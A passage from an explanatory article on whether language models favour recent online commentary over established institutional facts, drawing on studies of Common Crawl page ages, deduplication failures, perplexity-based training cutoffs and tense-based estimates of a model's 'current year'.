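# Do language models give recent commentary more weight than lasting institutional facts?

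## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people ask them what the law allows, which treatment doctors recommend or how high unemployment is. Most of what a model can produce on these subjects comes from text that its developer collected, largely from the web, and much of the web is commentary from the last few years. The worry is that a model will present often-repeated opinion as settled fact. This worry combines several claims that need different evidence.

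### How developers build a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers first gather an enormous number of examples from across the internet, then filter out harmful material and delete duplicates. Deleting duplicates removes copies of the same page, but it is much less effective at removing many posts that make the same point in different words.

Next comes pretraining, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training pushes down the sum

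$$-\sum_{i} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th token and $p$ is the probability that the model gave it after the tokens before it. Nothing in this expression stands for the author of the text or the day it appeared. A token from a statute counts as much as a token from a forum post unless the developer decides otherwise. The model can still pick up some of the difference, because statutes do not read like forum posts and some pages carry a date, but it has to get this from the words themselves.

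Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, estimate that the leading models of early 2024 were trained on 13 trillion tokens of text. A person reading 150 words a minute without a break would need more than 164,000 years to finish it.

A model's training cutoff is the date after which no text entered its training data. However, *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark meant to locate cutoffs from a model's answers, detected several partial cutoffs in some models, possibly because different stages of training used text from different periods.

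Pretraining produces a "base model", which developers then refine. They fine-tune it by training it further on chosen examples, and they use reinforcement learning to reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Human raters judge some outputs, and programs check others, as they can in mathematics or coding. The developer then builds the model into a product, often with access to web search. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, without search or supplied documents. A chatbot that looks up the law before answering may give the right answer whatever its weights contain, so researchers must switch search off to test the effects of training.

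### Institutional facts and recent discourse

An institutional fact is something that a recognised body has made true or certified, and that stays valid until that body changes it. Statutes, court precedents, clinical guidelines and official statistics are examples. A country's Tenancy Act, for instance, might cap the deposit on a rented home at two months' rent. If parliament passed the Act in 2004 and hasn't changed the cap since, the cap is still two months, regardless of what anyone writes about it.

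Recent discourse is the commentary of the last few years in news, blogs, forums and social media, whether or not it is accurate. Suppose that in 2024 a minister in the same country suggested a cap of one month, which newspapers reported and landlords argued about online. By 2026 tenants can read in thousands of posts that one month is the legal maximum, though parliament has taken no action.

Commentary that contradicts the deposit cap is always wrong, because the cap is whatever parliament enacted. Guidelines and statistics are less clear-cut. A guideline states a judgement about what helps patients, and its critics may turn out to be right before the issuing body revises it. A model that repeats the critics could then be right about the medicine but misreport what the guideline recommends. The questions "what does the guideline recommend?" and "what works best?" therefore need separate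 answers, and only the first tests whether a model retains an institutional fact.

### Three claims that can come apart

Stated carefully, the worry contains three claims:

1. Most of the text that models learn from is recent.
2. Models repeat the most frequent claim on a subject, even when the responsible body has said something else.
3. Models answer with today's version of a rule or fact when a different date governs the question.

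Each of these claims can be true when the others are false. A model trained on overwhelmingly recent text could still follow the Tenancy Act if the developer gave official sources extra weight. A model trained mostly on old books could favor often-repeated statements over authoritative ones, and it would then repeat old opinions. And a model might apply today's rule to an old dispute because most questions people ask are about today.

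A model would mistake fashionable opinion for fact only if contrary commentary on the topic were both recent and plentiful, and if the model gave more weight to the quantity of commentary than to the authority of sources. The claim does not concern how a model handles old and new versions of a rule.

Finding out how old the training text is requires dating the documents, which is difficult because a crawler may collect a page years after it was written. Testing the effect of repetition requires different experiments, which don't need dates. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models prompts containing conflicting tables of information, each labelled with a kind of source. Models preferred a government source to a social media source, but the preference flipped when the social media claim appeared in two tables, even when the extra table added no new source. The experiment shows that authority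 and repetition can have opposing effects, and that researchers can measure which is stronger. It tested only text in the prompt, so it cannot settle what happens to text absorbed in training.

### Two opposite errors about dates

If the imaginary parliament did cut the cap to one month for leases signed from 1 January 2026, a model could make two mistakes. Staleness is giving a superseded fact as current. Newer-version preference is using the current version of a rule or fact where an earlier one applies. The table compares both with the case in which parliament never acted.

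| What parliament did | Lease in question | Correct cap | Mistaken answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the cap from January 2026 | Signed March 2026 | One month | Two months | Staleness |
| Cut the cap from January 2026 | Signed March 2023, in court now | Two months | One month | Newer-version preference |
| Nothing | Signed March 2026 | Two months | One month | Taking recent discourse for law |

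The 2023 lease keeps its old cap because of a principle lawyers call non-retroactivity. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law that applies generally depends on when the legally relevant events happened, not on the date of the judgment. There are exceptions, such as when a new provision may apply to earlier events to fill a gap in the earlier law. Working out which version applies therefore takes more than knowing both versions and their dates.

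Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, drew the same contrast for German statutes, calling the two errors "post-cutoff staleness" and "recency bias", and wrote a separate set of questions for each. A model that always gave the newest rule would answer every question about fresh amendments correctly and fail every question about an old case, while a model that never learned the amendments would do the reverse. Pushing a model towards newer text should therefore reduce staleness but may well increase recency bias.

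Neither error shows that a model defers to fashionable opinion. When parliament changed the cap, both candidate answers came from parliament. The new statute is more recent but just as institutional as the one it replaced, so a model that applies it to a 2023 lease is relying on the right authority but has the wrong date. Huang and colleagues compare the number of "old-to-new" errors, where a model cites China's Civil Code although an earlier statute governs, with the number of "new-to-old" errors, where it does the reverse. This is a sound way to measure preference for newer versions, but the comparison doesn't include blogs or newspapers. The models in the study could usually tell, when asked directly, whether a provision came from the Code or an older statute, but they had trouble applying this to a case.

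Staleness is just as ambiguous. The new cap may have been introduced after the training cutoff, so the model could not have learned about it. Or it may have been introduced before the cutoff, but two decades of pages about the two-month cap outweighed a few months of pages about its replacement. The second explanation is a volume effect, here favouring the old rule: a claim becomes more probable because people repeat it often, regardless of who makes it.

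The table also shows that scoring answers without examining what produced them can be misleading. "One month" is wrong both for the 2023 lease and in the country where parliament did nothing, but the two errors have largely different causes.

### The view that models lag behind

Several writers hold that models make the opposite error and are slow to pick up new ideas. In *LLMs are lagging indicators*, the humanities scholar Hollis Robbins compares models to economic statistics such as the unemployment rate, which confirm a trend after it has happened. Robbins argues that a model picks up a new idea only once it appears often enough in the training text, which takes time. Slang has to travel from private chats to stable web pages, and a professional practice may be out of date by the time anyone has documented it. Robbins concludes that models are best used as "archives of consensus".

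Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, which Robbins cites, expected to find models overfitted to current events but found that they generally favoured older knowledge. Magnani and Clindaniel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past*, generated hundreds of texts and images of Neanderthal life and compared them with the scholarly literature. The output matched the literature poorly and reflected dated knowledge. They used GPT-3.5 and DALL-E 3, which are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models would do on Neanderthals.

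Felin and Holweg give the sharpest version of the argument by imagining a language model trained on everything written up to 1633 and asked about Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun. The works of Aristotle and Ptolemy and the popular textbooks would far outnumber the few texts supporting Copernicus, so the model would reject Galileo's claim. They argue that when a model states a truth, it does so because people have stated it more often than the alternatives. McBride (2026), in *Mean Articulation Machines*, likewise attributes both the strengths and the failures of models to their sensitivity to frequency. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, expect models to be most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare or new.

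The imaginary model in the 1633 example gives the old view because most of the text favours it. If most of the text on a subject dated from the past three years, the same mechanism would produce the recent view. The lag argument therefore relies on the claim that models favour whichever view is repeated most often. The argument and the worry differ over whether older or recent text is in the majority, which can be settled by counting.

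The two sides are also talking about different periods of time. Robbins is writing about ideas so new that hardly anyone has put them on a web page. The one-month deposit rumour is two years old and appears in thousands of posts, so a model whose knowledge is a year out of date could still repeat it, even if it missed this month's slang.

A model whose knowledge lags behind the present can still misrepresent the more distant past. Underwood (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that a present-day model does not produce text consistent with period style even when the prompt includes examples of period prose, and warns that such models may carry present-day knowledge and norms into settings where they do not belong. If most of a model's training text dates from a few years before its release, its answers will seem out of date to someone asking about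 this spring and anachronistic to someone asking about 1900.

Two other replies help in judging how strong the lag view is. A reader commenting under Robbins's essay points out that the delay comes from how companies currently train and release models. A model that reads 500 years of text in six months already reads about a thousand days of writing per day of training, so adding today's writing would add little work. Another reader had already argued that a model fed with live data would still repeat whatever most people were saying, only sooner. If so, faster updating would shrink the lag and make the deposit rumour more dangerous.

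The other reply is that Felin and Holweg's imaginary model has only been pretrained. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers can teach a real model to prefer a correct answer over a common one, and this has worked very well in mathematics. It is less clear that it helps with the deposit cap, because the number two can't be calculated. Somebody has to look it up in the Act and build the result into the training.

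### What a direct test needs

A direct test starts from an institutional fact that has not changed for a long time. If the rule changed recently, a wrong answer could come from outdated knowledge or from a preference for newer versions, and the answer alone would not show which. The imaginary Tenancy Act is suitable as long as parliament doesn't change it.

It also needs a wave of recent commentary, published before the training cutoff, that contradicts the fact. A columnist who writes that the cap should fall from two months to one is attacking the law but reporting it correctly, so every such column in the training data repeats the correct figure. Only posts asserting that the cap *is* one month count against the fact. Telling the two apart requires reading each passage for what it asserts, which a keyword search can't do.

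The third requirement is a count of how often the fact and the claim contradicting it each appear in the training text. Without these counts, a wrong answer has too many possible explanations. The model may, for example, have seen almost nothing about deposits and guessed. With counts for many facts, researchers could see whether correct answers become rarer as the contrary share grows, and whether models still follow an official source when ten or a hundred posts contradict it. They would also want to test facts contradicted by old myths that are as common as the recent commentary. If models fail on the old myths just as often, the cause is repetition, with no added effect from recency.

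In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide a partial precedent for the counting. They connect models' output to the sources of their training text, and conclude that state-controlled media can shape the output by influencing how that text is produced. This is the right kind of link to look for, but state outlets are both official and prolific, so the case cannot show which quality affects the output.

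The main obstacle is access to the training text. Some developers are open about how they build their models, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public knows little about how most advanced models are built. When a model's training text is unpublished, the nearest substitute for a count is to compare two versions from the same developer, one with a cutoff before the wave of commentary and one with a cutoff after it. A switch from "two months" to "one month" would be suggestive, but weaker evidence than a count, because successive versions differ in many ways besides their cutoff dates.

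## How old is the text that models learn from?

Most of the web text that outsiders can inspect comes from Common Crawl, a foundation that copies part of the public web about once a month and gives the copies away. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, trace many corpora (collections of training text) wholly or partly to Common Crawl, including C4, the Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and the web portions of the training data for GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM. Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, puts the total at more than 100 billion pages since 2008. Every copy has an exact crawl date, but it is much harder to find out when the text was written.

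### One page, several dates

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages and notes the links on them for later visits. Common Crawl's crawler builds each month's list of pages to visit from addresses it already knows, and ranks them by a score that is high for sites only a few links away from many others. Common Crawl reports that its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages.

Common Crawl mostly revisits addresses it has crawled before. Its *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.10 billion pages, of which 479 million, or about 23%, came from addresses that no earlier crawl had reached. The share of new addresses was higher in the spring, about 30% based on the figures in *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). These shares don't measure the age of the text, because a new address may hold old writing and an old address, such as a newspaper's front page, may hold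 new text.

Suppose parliament wrote the imaginary Tenancy Act in 2004, the government put it online in 2012, and the crawler fetched it in June 2026. A researcher who sorts pages by crawl date would file the Act under 2026, next to the rumours about it.

Reading the date off the page seldom works. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) reports that in copies of Wikipedia from different years, over 97% of the articles in each copy never mention the year of that copy. Web servers can send a "Last-Modified" date with a page, but only about 17% of the pages in the 2019 and 2023 crawls that Thompson examined had one, and these dates are unreliable. In a sample from the 2023 crawl, over 10 million pages had dates in 2023 and only 1.3 million had earlier ones. Thompson compared the dates on 7.4 million of the pages with the time of the crawler's visit, and 53% matched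 to the second because software had assembled the page in response to the crawler's request. If the Tenancy Act were served this way, it would have a new date at every visit.

Researchers therefore use outside records to date web pages. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of how computers answer questions about time, describes Carbon Date, a tool that combines several of these records, including the first tweet that linked to a page and the page's first archived copy.

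Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, estimated the age of the pages in C4, a corpus of 156 billion tokens filtered from the April 2019 crawl. They drew one million addresses at random and looked up when the Internet Archive, a library of old web pages, had first indexed each one. By this measure, 92% of the pages date from 2011 to 2019, and a small share date from the ten years before that.

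This proxy mostly makes text look too recent. The Archive can't index a page before it exists, and Dodge and colleagues warn that it sometimes does so many months late. The error is larger when the text is older than its web page. Google's patent collection, which contributes more tokens to C4 than any other website, includes text scanned from paper patents, so a patent from the 1970s would count as a page from the 2010s. Text can also look too old, as when a ministry's staff rewrite its homepage every week but the Archive first indexed the address in 1999. Nobody has measured how far the two errors offset each other in C4.

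The Archive had indexed only about 65% of the addresses. Even if every unindexed page were from before 2011, which is very unlikely, the Archive's dates would still place about 60% of C4 in 2011–2019. So most of the pages probably went online in the nine years before the crawl. But the figure doesn't show how much of C4 comes from the last two or three of those years, the part that would count as recent commentary.

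### Pages that disappear

People were writing on the web long before 2011, so the thin tail must be partly due to old pages going offline. Paris and colleagues estimated the turnover from how many addresses in one crawl turn up again in a later one, and how many different addresses a series of crawls collects in total. No single survival rate fit both counts, so they used a model with a permanent core, which every crawl captures, and a shell of sites that come and go. For Common Crawl between 2020 and 2025, the core contains about 40% of domains (whole sites, such as wikipedia.org).

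Single pages are far less durable than sites. For these the researchers used the German Academic Web, an archive that crawled outwards from about 150 German academic homepages twice a year from 2013 to 2019. Only about 6% of its pages belonged to the permanent core, and the others had a 62% chance of lasting from one crawl to the next. After four half-yearly rounds that leaves

$$0.06 + 0.94 \times 0.62^4 \approx 0.20$$

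or about a fifth of the pages after two years. This overstates the loss somewhat. Paris and colleagues point out that their survival rate describes what the crawler can see, and a page that drops out of its reach may still be online. The shell is also uneven, so its most stable pages probably last much longer than the average suggests.

Thompson found that the 2019 and 2023 crawls overlap by less than 0.4%, but this is weaker evidence that pages have disappeared. Each crawl samples only part of a very large web, so two crawls can differ almost completely even if every page stays online.

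Common Crawl describes its raw files as immutable once written, so a blog post crawled in 2014 can be used to train a model in 2026 even if its author deleted it in 2016. But Common Crawl never captured a post from 2004 that disappeared in 2006, because its first crawl came later. As a result, web corpora contain little text from before about 2010, however much people wrote at the time.

The losses may also favour institutions. Paris and colleagues describe the core as the well-linked part of the web, which any well-designed crawler would keep visiting. It probably includes a national database of statutes but not a landlord's blog. If so, the Tenancy Act would appear in many crawls, and most individual posts about it in only a few. How much this raises the Act's share of the training text depends on whether developers keep the repeated copies.

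### Which version a model knows best

Dating pages shows what goes into a corpus. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, worked from the other end and looked for the date in the finished model. They used a measure called perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts a piece of text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

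Perplexity takes the sum that training reduces, averages it over the $n$ tokens of the text, and converts the result back from logarithms. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. Text that appears many times in a model's training data gets a low perplexity. If an encyclopedia article on deposits gave the cap as two months until 2025 and one month from 2026, a model trained mostly on the earlier version should give that version a lower perplexity.

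Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version and averaged the results by month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Because the low point is often broad, they advise reading it as a range of dates. The table shows the results for models whose training data they knew at least in outline.

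| Model | Wikipedia copy that developers supplied | Version that the model predicts best |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J | March 2020, included three times | March 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| LLaMA | August 2022 | A few months before RedPajama's |
| Falcon-RW | None, and wikipedia.org blocked | Around January 2020 |

RedPajama's developers trained it on a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but it still matched the Wikipedia of nearly four years earlier. The result doesn't seem to depend on model size or the choice of articles. The curves for LLaMA models with 7 billion and 65 billion weights had their low point in the same place, and so did those for the Pythia models, though the curves of the smaller ones were noisier. The estimates also held steady with far fewer articles, becoming unreliable only at about 50.

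News articles gave a different result when Cheng and colleagues ran the same test on 500 *New York Times* articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. Perplexity rose in early 2020, when the web crawls in the models' training data ended, so for news the effective cutoff agreed with the stated one. Wikipedia editors keep rewriting the same article, but a newspaper publishes an article once and leaves it alone, so there are no older versions of it. Cheng and colleagues group legal texts with Wikipedia, and guidelines and official statistics belong there too, since the responsible bodies revise them under the same name. A model could therefore be up to date on the news about a reform but several years behind on the text of the law.

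Perplexity measures familiarity with wording, which is not quite the same as belief. A model may predict 2019 phrasing most easily and still give a 2023 figure when asked. The articles are also unusual, because the most-edited pages have more competing versions than most pages. The models are now old, though *LLMLagBench* found partial cutoffs in some later ones.

### Old copies in new crawls

To find out why the models lagged, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data. They indexed nearly 4 trillion tokens from several corpora, looked up each of the 5,000 articles, and matched every near-copy to the monthly version it most resembled. A passage counted as a near-copy if changing at most a fifth of its characters would turn it into one of the versions. In RedPajama's training data, over 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions earlier than 2023, and the largest group dated from around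 mid-2019, the period for which the model's perplexity was lowest.

One cause is that new crawls contain old text. Other websites copy Wikipedia articles and never update them, so a crawl from 2023 picks up versions going back to 2016. Falcon-RW's developers excluded everything from wikipedia.org, expecting to add a clean copy later, but the model still learned Wikipedia articles from copies on other sites. Newer crawls therefore add less new information than their dates suggest.

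The other cause is that developers' software for removing duplicates misses many of them. C4's developers kept only one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage, yet Cheng and colleagues found two C4 documents that differed only in their spaces and line breaks. Other pairs differed only in a few citation numbers. In RedPajama, they found exact duplicates that should have been removed. These failures inflate the count of old versions most, because old versions have had years to spread, while the official copy from 2023 usually appears once.

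The Pythia models come close to an experiment on this point. Their developers trained one set on the Pile, which contains three copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia, and another set on a version with the duplicates removed. The second set lost the sharp low point at March 2020 and matched an earlier date instead. Removing duplicates is normally good practice, but here it removed the extra copies of the March 2020 version and left older copies from the web. This supports the view from the previous section that quantity decides which version a model knows best. However, old text was more plentiful in this case, and all the competing versions came from the same encyclopedia, so the result doesn't show what happens when rumours compete with an official source.

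### How crawls change from year to year

Even if new crawls are full of old text, the crawl date is still a useful guide to what a corpus contains. Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021), in *No News is Good News*, trained three small models on crawls from 2013, 2016 and 2020 and tested them on news sentences from 2011. The later the crawl, the worse the model predicted the sentences. The later crawls contained enough new text to make them less like the writing of 2011.

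Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, did this on a much larger scale with three widely used corpora: FineWeb-Edu (crawls from 2013 to 2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013 to 2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013 to 2024). They sorted the documents by year of crawl and compared each year with 2013. In all three corpora, documents grew longer, and the mix of subjects and the average meaning of the text moved steadily away from their starting points. They measured meaning with software that turns documents into lists of numbers. By this measure, the change within a single corpus became about as large as the original distance between DCLM and Nemotron-CC. The scores used to filter pages for two of the corpora stayed nearly constant over the years, so changes in filtering don't seem to explain these changes in the text.

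Some of the drift comes from the crawler, though. The sharpest change in every corpus falls in 2017, when the number of different hosts doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two. That year Common Crawl began to add pages within two links of the million most popular websites. Anyone who treated crawl years as writing years would mistake this wider coverage for a change in what people were writing about.

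Text written by AI is a more recent change. Thomas and colleagues used a program to estimate how likely a text is to come from a language model. In FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC, the estimates were flat until the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, then rose sharply. The frequency of four telltale phrases, including "delve" and "rich tapestry", followed the same pattern. Two separate measures rising at the same time are good evidence of a real increase, even though detectors make mistakes and people pick up phrases from each other. Neither measure reliably shows how much of the web is written by AI. Some machine-made text is older, as C4 already contained patents that software had translated into English.

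AI-written pages make the age of text harder to define. A page that a chatbot wrote in 2025 is dated 2025, but unless the chatbot searched the web, its facts come from training data that is at least a year or two older. If a model with a 2023 cutoff is used to fill a property website with articles on tenancy law, those articles add new pages that describe the law as it stood in 2023, along with any mistakes in the model's account of it. All of the dating methods above would date these articles as recent.

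Thomas and colleagues also tested whether the drift affects what models learn. For every crawl year in each corpus they trained a separate model with 411 million weights, on about 8.2 billion tokens. Then they tested each model on text from every other year. Some years are simply harder to predict than others, so they subtracted the score of the model that had trained on the test year:

$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t)$$

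Here $L(s,t)$ is the loss of a model trained on text from year $s$ and tested on text from year $t$. Loss is the average inside the perplexity formula, so lower is better. If the 2014 model had a loss of 3.2 on text from 2020, and the 2020 model had a loss of 3.0 on that text, the excess loss would be 0.2.

Excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the distance between them. It was also higher when a model trained on an early year was tested on a later one than when a model trained on the later year was tested on the early one. Thomas and colleagues attribute this to time running in one direction. The stray copies in *Dated Data* suggest how this could happen. A crawl from 2022 contains plenty of text from 2014, so the later model was already trained on some text from the earlier period, whereas a crawl from 2014 contains nothing from 2022. Because the experiment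 dates text by crawl year, it can't separate this effect from changes in what people write.

Thomas and colleagues found a reason for developers to prefer new text. They trained some models on all FineWeb data up to a given year and others on only the last five years of it. The models trained on only recent data were usually better at predicting the following year's web pages and medical abstracts, but there was no clear difference on scientific preprints. The researchers advise developers to sample old crawls less often without dropping them. Following this advice will produce a model that better predicts next year's web, but it will also reduce the share of the corpus made up of text found only in old crawls.

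### News, blogs, law and journals

Age alone doesn't show whether text is commentary. In *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), researchers used software to sort the documents in all of the more than 90 Common Crawl releases up to August 2023. Homepages, news articles and blogs made up over 65% of the documents. Law, finance and science were among the rarest subjects, and the researchers recommended adding court records, company filings and academic papers from other sources.

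Filtering changes the mix of text. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports that one filtered corpus was 15.94% tutorials, 15.12% nonfiction writing, 14.56% knowledge articles and 11.54% personal blogs. News articles had a smaller share than blogs, and question-and-answer forums and legal notices were minimal. The two sets of figures use different categories, so they can't be compared directly, but the filtered corpus clearly has more explanatory text than the raw web.

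Its categories come from *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025). "Legal notices" are terms of service, privacy policies and licence agreements, so a low figure for them doesn't mean that the corpus lacks statutes. "Nonfiction writing" includes editorials and essays, which are commentary, as well as memoirs and obituaries. "Knowledge articles" are neutral in style and come from moderated platforms such as Wikipedia or from reputable publishers. Recent discourse, in the sense used here, is spread over at least four of the 24 formats and mixed with older writing in each, and the formats don't indicate when a text was written.

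Two newer projects come closer to separating lasting text from passing text. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) labelled more than three billion documents with 18 properties, including how quickly a document loses its value with time. *CORTEX* (2026) divided a corpus into time-related and time-invariant documents and found that the time-invariant ones made up a larger share of the high-quality text than of the whole corpus. So developers who filter for quality probably also raise the share of lasting text, without intending to. This should help with facts that never change, but it is less clear that it helps with institutional facts, which last for years and then change on a particular day.

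Filters can also exclude official text. Idahl and colleagues note that legal analysis may score badly on the widely used test of "educational value", because it contains close reasoning but isn't written to teach. Much of the best material is in PDF files, which ordinary web corpora mostly leave out. Among German documents, they rated 21.4% of a PDF collection as excellent, compared with 2.4% of a web corpus, and found about twelve times as much analytical reasoning in the PDFs. Reports, judgments and journal articles often circulate as PDFs, so a developer's decision to include PDFs could affect what a model learns about the Tenancy Act more than any change to the web crawl.

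Collections of books and public records would add older text, often with reliable dates. But Wettig and colleagues describe a shift from early corpora such as the Pile, which combined many chosen sources, to FineWeb and DCLM, which take all their text from Common Crawl. Developers of commercial models may add large unpublished libraries of their own.

The share of a whole corpus that each kind of text makes up can mislead, because a model learns about the deposit cap from the passages that mention deposits. If law makes up only 1% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that is still 100 billion tokens, which may include dozens of copies of the Act and of the textbooks that quote it. Passages repeating the rumour have to outnumber those copies, and the total volume of blogs and news in the corpus is weak evidence of whether they do.

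### Recent pages, older versions

The first of the three claims behind the worry, that most training text is recent, is true by historical standards. Most of the text in C4 went online within nine years of its crawl, and very little of it before 2000. C4 contains far more text from the 2010s than from all earlier decades of the web combined. But training text is old relative to the developer's announced cutoff. RedPajama's training data included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model's knowledge best matched the 2019 version.

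This suggests that models will tend to be out of date on institutional facts that change, because outdated copies add to the old version's head start. If a fact hasn't changed, the older copies help protect it from being displaced by recent commentary. The two-month cap had twenty years to spread across the web before the minister's suggestion in 2024, while the rumour had two years to spread before 2026.

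## Do models lean towards the newest or the oldest part of their training text?

The answer depends on the test. Models use verb tenses as if the present were close to the end of their training text, but their factual answers often date from years earlier. Researchers have tested models on grammar, predicting dated text, recalling dated facts and choosing between two versions of a fact. Only the last test is close to the question about the deposit cap.

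### The year implied by verb tense

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used verb tense to infer which year a model treats as the present, without asking it directly. They gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and measured the probabilities of the next word. "Was" and "were" place the year in the past, while "is", "are" and "will" place it in the present or future. On average, these five words together had more than 90% of the probability, so ignoring all other words loses little.

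They repeated this for every year from 1950 to 2050 and took the first year $y$ for which

$$p_y(\text{was, were}) < p_y(\text{is, are, will})$$

Suppose a model gives the past forms 70% and the other three 25% after "In 2021 there", but 40% and 55% after "In 2022 there". Its tense-based year is then 2022.

The 13 base models in the test had training cutoffs between September 2020 and December 2023. The tense-based year missed the cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method from *Dated Data*. The comparison is a little unfair to the perplexity method, because the version of Wikipedia that a model predicts best can be years older than its cutoff. For example, RedPajama's tense-based year of 2021 and its effective Wikipedia cutoff of mid-2019 can both be right.

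The tense-based year was one or two years before the cutoff year in eight models, matched it in four, and was later only in the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops the OLMo 2 models, publishes their training data.

The result held when van Adrichem and colleagues changed the wording or put the verb before the year, as in "The party was fun in 2021". But it disappeared when they named an event instead of a year. OLMo 2's training data ends in 2023, yet the models still preferred the past tense after "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which refers to the 2026 Games. The models have learned which verb tenses go with which year numbers, but they are far from having a general sense of what has already happened.

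### Why the most common year is not "now"

Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the present year implied by OLMo 2's use of tense stayed at 2020 or later throughout the training they examined. In its training data, however, the phrase "In [year]" most often names 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second. OLMo 2 therefore does not appear to treat the most frequently mentioned year as the present.

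The reason is probably the way people write about dates. Someone writing in 2008 could say "in 2008 there will be an election", but anyone writing about that election later would say "there was". The past tense is therefore more common for any year followed by plenty of later writing, however often people mention that year. Only the last year or two have too little later text for the past tense to dominate. By this reasoning, the tense should change near the end of a corpus even if recent text is a modest share of it. The tense-based year shows roughly where the text stops, but is very weak evidence of which period most influences a model's answers.

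Van Adrichem and colleagues checked the link to the data by counting how often the exact phrase "In [year] there" appeared followed by one of the five verbs. They also counted all sentences containing both "in [year]" and one of the verbs. They then applied the same rule to both counts as to the models.

| | After or within the first stage | After or within the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion weights | 2021 | 2023 |
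| OLMo 2, 7 billion weights | 2022 | 2024 |
| Count of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Count of sentences with year and verb | 2017 | 2023 |

The first stage used a large general web corpus, and the second used a smaller, curated, higher-quality mix. After the second stage, the year had shifted by two, to where that stage's own text would put it. If the models had averaged all their training text, the larger first stage should have kept the year at about 2021 or 2022. This suggests that text from late in training has more influence than its volume would predict.

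The two stages differ in content as well as order, though, so the comparison can't show how much of the shift came from order alone. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) keeps the facts the same and changes only their order in training, but it studies a different question, how easily a model's knowledge can be updated.

There is more direct evidence that training order has a lasting effect on a model. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on six datasets in sequence. They found a pattern in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text, that ordered the datasets by how recently the model had trained on them. Further training on a mixture of the datasets did not erase this pattern. "Recently" here refers to the order of training, not to when the text was written. If a developer trained a model on rumours from 2024 and then on the 2004 Tenancy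 Act, the Act would be the more recent text in this sense.

### Telling a model what year it is

Van Adrichem and colleagues also asked for the year directly, using ten differently worded prompts. After pretraining, the smaller OLMo 2's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it answered 2023 every time.

To find out why, they changed the fine-tuning data. When they shifted every year in it by a fixed amount, the year the model gave shifted by almost exactly the same amount. When they removed every example containing a year, the model's answers settled on 2021. So fine-tuning teaches a model to give one consistent year, and the dates in the examples largely determine which one.

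Developers often state the date in a system prompt, an instruction the model receives before the user's first message. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller OLMo 2 with such a prompt, then tested it with every year from 1900 to 2250 as the current year. The year the model stated matched the prompt in 94.6% of the 351 trials, but the tense-based year matched in only 1.7% and always fell between 2019 and 2030.

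The 1.7% comes from a very small model, and some larger ones did better. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the year it was given, and its tense-based year matched that year in 53.3% of trials, the highest share of any model in the study. But larger models didn't always do better, and the 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5 matched in only 1.1% of trials. A chatbot that correctly reports the year as 2026 may therefore still write about 2025 as if it were in the future.

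### Predicting text from different years

The terms for leaning one way or the other come from Zhu and colleagues. Nostalgia bias is over-reliance on historical data, and neophilia bias is too much emphasis on what is new. They measured both with bits per character, a relative of perplexity:

$$\text{BPC}(T) = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})}{\text{number of characters in } T}$$

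The top line is the sum that training reduces for a text $T$ of $N$ tokens. Dividing by the number of characters makes it possible to compare models that split text into tokens differently. A lower figure means better prediction.

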